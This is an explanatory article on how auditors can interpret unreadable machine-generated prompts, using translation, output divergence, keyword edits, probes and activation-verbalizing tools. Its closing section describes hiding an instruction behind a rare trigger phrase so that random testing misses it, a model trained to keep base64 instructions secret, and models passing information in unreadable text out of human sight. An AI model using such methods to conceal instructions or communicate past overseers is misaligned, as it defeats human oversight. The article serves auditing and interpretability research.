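The easiest way to interpret an unreadable prompt is to ask a model to translate it, as Duan and colleagues did with their unnatural strings.

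| Translations back into plain English | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the original | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Word overlap with the original (F1) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Passed an automatic check of meaning (entailment) | 0.86 | 0.65 |

In the arithmetic column, the share of translations that pass the check of meaning is slightly lower than the share that exactly match the original. An exact match has the same meaning as the original, so the checking program must have rejected at least one. The true share of arithmetic translations with the right meaning is therefore probably higher than 0.65. High word overlap is weak evidence of the right meaning here, since a translation can get every word right except the number that decides the answer.

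The search also selected these strings for being translatable, so a high score mainly shows that the search worked. A prompt made for another purpose may have no plain equivalent, and a model will often return a fluent sentence anyway. Translation is a good way to get a candidate reading, but the reading still needs testing.

The outputs of an unreadable prompt can also hint at what it says. Melamed and colleagues took 100 responses that the chat model Vicuna had written to a plain instruction and asked GPT-4 what prompt could have produced them, without showing it the instruction. Someone with an unreadable prompt can do the same with its outputs, then check the guess against the keywords that survived pruning.

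### Comparing the outputs

To test a reading r of an unreadable prompt u, the tester can collect n responses d₁ to dₙ to the unreadable prompt and compute how much less likely they are after the reading:

D(u‖r) ≈ (1/n) Σ [log P(dᵢ | u) − log P(dᵢ | r)]

Melamed and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the full responses to two prompts. They used this measure to compare the original instructions with GPT-4's guesses and with the unreadable prompts their search had found.

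| Original instruction | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the guess | Divergence of the unreadable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |

Both guesses look good to a person, but the one about soil leaves out the number two and mentions a garden, so the model would probably write a longer answer addressed to a gardener. Across 100 instructions, the unreadable prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

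This comparison favours the unreadable prompts, because the search had minimised the same divergence. It still shows that a reading can get the topic right but miss details that affect the output.

The divergence adds up over the whole response, so a figure like 16.3 is hard to interpret alone. A tester can compare it with the divergence between several paraphrases of the same reading, and with the divergence between the unreadable prompt and an empty one. If paraphrases typically differ by 15, a reading that scores 16 is about as close as can be expected. If an empty prompt scores 18, the reading explains very little.

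A tester can also search for a readable prompt directly. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unlikely text to their search, the resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens and still beat GPT-4's guess in 81% of cases. However, these prompts matched the original less closely than those found without the penalty. A tester could use this kind of search to improve a reading that is nearly right.

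### Changing a keyword and predicting the result

Similar outputs are stronger evidence for a reading of a prompt if the reading also predicts how the output changes when the prompt is edited. One machine-generated prompt in the experiments by Rakotonirina and colleagues contains "Phoenix", and Pythia-6.9B continues it with a phrase that ends "making it the largest city in Arizona." Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in the prompt changes "Arizona" to "Canada" in the output.

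The word "Toronto" doesn't appear in the part that changed, so copying can't explain the result. The model must have used learned information about where the city is. Copying could explain another of the paper's examples, in which replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changes "the color of the mushroom" to "the color of the face".

To find out how common such changes are, Rakotonirina and colleagues collected all the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. They measured similarity with FastText, which represents words that occur in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers. The replacement token was closer to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original token.

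If the replacement's meaning had no influence on the new word, the two figures should be about equal. The 11-point gap therefore suggests that meaning has some influence, but the tendency is weak. In about two cases out of five, the replacement was no closer to the new word than to the old one. The result also covers only the tidiest 3% of replacements, and most of the others changed the continuation much more. However, FastText is a rough measure and may miss some real connections.

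These examples were noticed after the fact, but a tester should write down the prediction first. If the Phoenix prompt describes the largest city in its region, "Chicago" should produce "Illinois" and "Houston" should produce "Texas". Sacramento is a harder test because it isn't the largest city in California. If the model calls it the largest anyway, the phrase "largest city" comes from the prompt, and the keyword supplies only the place.

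A few correct predictions of this kind would be strong evidence for the reading. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the new token may just have broken up a group of fragments.

### What a list of keywords leaves out

Even a complete list of keywords may not determine the meaning. One of the arithmetic problems in the study by Duan and colleagues begins, "Brandon sold 86 geckos last year. He sold twice that many the year before." This means he sold 172 the year before. Someone who has only the words "Brandon", "sold", "86", "geckos", "twice", "last year" and "year before" can't tell which year the 86 refers to, or whether it is the number before or after doubling.

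| Possible reading | Last year | The year before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 last year, twice that many the year before (original) | 86 | 172 | 258 |
| 86 the year before, twice that many last year | 172 | 86 | 258 |
| 86 last year, which was twice the year before | 86 | 43 | 129 |
| 86 the year before, which was twice last year | 43 | 86 | 129 |

If 86 is last year's figure, the answer for the year before could be 172 or 43. A model that answers 172 has chosen the right reading. A model that gives the correct total of 258 may still have misread the prompt, because swapping the two years gives the same total. To separate all four readings, the tester has to ask about each year.

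A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model recovered the order from the string. School problems often state a number and then double it, so a model could guess the original reading from the keywords. These problems also come from GSM8K, a public test set the model may have seen in training.

A better test would use the swapped version, which contains exactly the same words as the original: "Brandon sold 86 geckos the year before. He sold twice that many last year." A researcher could search for an unnatural string for each version and ask the model the same two questions about each string. If the model gives the right figures for both, it must be getting the relationship from the strings themselves.

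### Evidence that models recover the order

Duan and colleagues argue that models work out how the keywords fit together, and that the question helps them do it. They give three kinds of internal evidence.

#### Hidden states during the question

The model's hidden states for an unnatural string and its plain version grew more similar as the model processed the same question after each. The published evidence for this is three examples.

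This is weak evidence that the model has reorganised the string. In a left-to-right model, later tokens can't change the hidden states of earlier ones, so the growing similarity must come from the question's own positions. The question's tokens are identical in both inputs, which would tend to make the states at those positions more alike after almost any two contexts. Duan and colleagues report no control for this, such as putting the same question after the shuffled words, or after a string about something else, and checking whether the states converged less.

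#### Words decoded from the middle layers

They also converted hidden states from intermediate layers into tokens with the unembedding matrix, which is normally applied to the last layer. They print each unnatural input only in a simplified form, with the noise removed and the keywords kept. For a sentence about a man called Ruiz, the simplified form was "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the decoded text ended with "receives a salary". For a sentence about Brandon, the decoded text included "He sold" and "sold twice", both in the original order.

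These fragments fit partial reordering, but next-word prediction is a simpler explanation. The unembedding matrix shows which tokens a state makes likely as the next word, and "sold" is likely after "He" whether or not the model has understood the problem. Neither decoded text is a complete sentence, and Brandon's doesn't connect the 86 to a year.

The simplified inputs also make the result hard to check. Brandon's simplified input leaves out 86, but the decoded text includes it, so the number was probably in the full string. Without the full strings, a reader can't tell how much of the decoded order was already there. With only two examples, the result is suggestive at best.

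#### A syntax tree

The last piece of evidence comes from a probe, a small model trained to extract one kind of information from hidden states. This probe was meant to recover a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Carly collected starfish", "Carly" and "starfish" both depend on "collected". The distance dᵢⱼ between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is two for "Carly" and "starfish".

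Duan and colleagues trained a matrix W on ordinary English sentences so that the hidden states h of Llama-3-8B would reproduce these distances:

dᵢⱼ ≈ ‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They then applied the probe to the unnatural version of "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". They marked one part of the resulting tree and paraphrased it as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack."

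The paraphrase is on the right topic, but in it the initiative launches the packaging, whereas in the original EcoGardens launches the initiative. A syntax tree should capture that kind of relationship. The probe gives a set of distances for any input, including random tokens, so getting a tree isn't evidence by itself. A single plausible branch, selected by people who knew the original sentence, is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence.

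The models were more accurate with unnatural strings than with shuffled words, which is better evidence than any of these. However, the search may have done some of the reordering itself.

### The same answer by a different route

Even when a reading of a prompt produces the same outputs as the prompt itself, the model may process the two differently. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared plain and machine-generated prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place is in, on two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. On OPT-1.3b, the machine-generated prompts gave the right answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the plain ones.

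They recorded which units in the feed-forward layers were active. These layers process each position separately and seem to store much of a model's knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for two prompts of the same kind, and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. The comparisons between different kinds included a third kind of prompt, made of number vectors that match no token.

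When one of two prompts was machine-generated, agreement in their answers was also a poor predictor of how much their active units overlapped inside the model. For pairs of plain prompts in OPT-1.3b, the overlap had a correlation of 0.60 with how often the two prompts gave the same answer. The correlation was only 0.13 when a plain prompt was paired with a machine-generated one made of tokens.

Kervadec and colleagues also looked for units that one kind of prompt activated often and the others rarely. In the smaller model, the units typical of plain prompts responded most to ordinary words such as "why" and "noticed", while those typical of machine-generated prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". They tentatively suggest that only plain prompts use a linguistic part of the network. This suggestion is based on only 14 units for plain prompts and 4 for machine-generated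 prompts made of tokens.

Some of the difference may also come from shared vocabulary. The plain prompts for each fact were paraphrases that used many of the same words, and prompts with similar tokens tended to activate similar units. Comparing them with plain prompts in another language would show how much overlap to expect when the meaning stays the same and the words change. The overlap between plain and machine-generated prompts was higher in the larger model, so the gap could be smaller in current models, which are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

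It helps to test the reading on new questions. If the model processes the reading and the prompt differently, the two can produce the same answers to every question so far but different answers to the next one.

### Tools that put hidden states into words

Since 2025, researchers have built much better tools for describing hidden states in plain language. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) divides them into those that give a hidden state to an unmodified language model and those that train a model to describe it.

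Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The tester runs the target model on a prompt and saves its states. The oracle then receives a question, such as whether a review is positive, together with placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a saved state v to the oracle's own state h, scaled to the same length:

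h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples. In one of its tasks, the oracle had to predict the text before or after the saved states.

One of their tests comes fairly close to reading an unreadable prompt. The target, a version of Llama-3.3-70B, had learned to follow instructions written in base64, a standard code that writes text as letters and digits, and to keep them secret. The oracle identified the hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Anyone can check the oracle's answer by decoding the base64, but the GoldMine string has no key, so a tester who doesn't know the original sentence can't check the answer this way.

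#### Descriptions without a question

An oracle's answer may depend on how the tester words the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together. One model describes a hidden state in text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state close to the original. The rebuilt states captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

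The descriptions often contain false details. One description of text about Korean historical records, for example, named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the tool to find hypotheses, which they check with other methods.

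One way to check a description is to edit it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and shifted the model's own state in the direction of the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. A tester could try the same with the GoldMine string by changing "rose" to "fell" in a description and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

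The descriptions can also become unreadable. In some early runs, the describing model gradually began to write garbled text while the rebuilt states became more accurate, so the two models were passing information in a form that people couldn't read. Starting from a model that had already learned to write summaries prevented this. In the finished versions, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the rebuilt state only slightly less accurate, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

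#### Whose reading is it?

A fluent description may come from the describing model's own interpretation of the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency. A trained describing model answered 64% of the questions from Llama's hidden states and 61% from Ministral's. The same models scored 64% and 68% when they read the original text without any hidden states.

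The hidden states contain enough information for the describing model to reconstruct the input. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to do that, and answers based on its reconstructions were about as good on most fact categories. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token texts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer states in up to 97.5% of cases. Finding the words "GoldMine" and "20%" in a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model has connected them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a describing model may base its explanation on a reconstruction of the input.

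When a describing model interprets a target model's hidden states for an unreadable prompt, it could reconstruct the gibberish from them and work out the meaning itself, even if the target model had failed to. A good control is to give the describing model the raw string with the same question. The hidden states add something only if they lead to a better answer than the string does, or if they reproduce the target model's own mistakes.

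Using a describing model from another family might make it easier to tell the two apart, but this has been difficult. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's states, it scored no more than 20% in any category. A newer system, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), adds a small adapter for each target model and reports cross-family results competitive with those of models describing their own states. There seem to be no published tests of these tools on unnatural strings, where the describing model would also receive hidden states unlike those in its training.

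### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who finds an unreadable prompt usually wants to know whether it contains anything harmful. If a plain-sentence reading of the prompt passes every test in the procedure, the prompt behaves like that sentence for one model, on the questions and outputs tested, but it could still encode something else.

The model matters because unreadable prompts made for one model don't work equally well on others. When Melamed and colleagues gave 100 unreadable prompts made for Vicuna to other models, 75 of Gemini Pro's answers got the top rating for following the original instruction. Only 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's did, and 59 got the lowest rating. A reading that is right for Gemini Pro would therefore be wrong for Claude 3 Haiku on many of the same prompts.

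The question matters too, because a model may treat an unnatural string differently from its plain version in an unrelated context, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. If the model treats the two differently on 1% of questions, an auditor who tries 100 random questions has a 37% chance of seeing no difference. Someone who wanted to hide an instruction could make it depend on a phrase so rare that random questions would almost never include it.

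Pruning doesn't solve this problem because it removes tokens that have no effect on the outputs tested, and those could include the tokens that respond to the rare phrase. Tools that describe hidden states may also miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe that trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

A safer option is to give the model the plain reading in place of the unreadable prompt. Anything the reading leaves out then can't affect the model, even if the auditor didn't find it. Melamed and colleagues mention paraphrasing as a defence against harmful prompts for a similar reason. The model performs somewhat worse if the reading misses useful details, but the auditor can measure that loss on ordinary tasks.

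This works only if someone can intervene before the model reads the prompt. When models exchange messages, unreadable text could pass between them without a person seeing it. Kervadec and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 and advised that developers keep models from drifting into unnatural language when people need to follow their exchanges.
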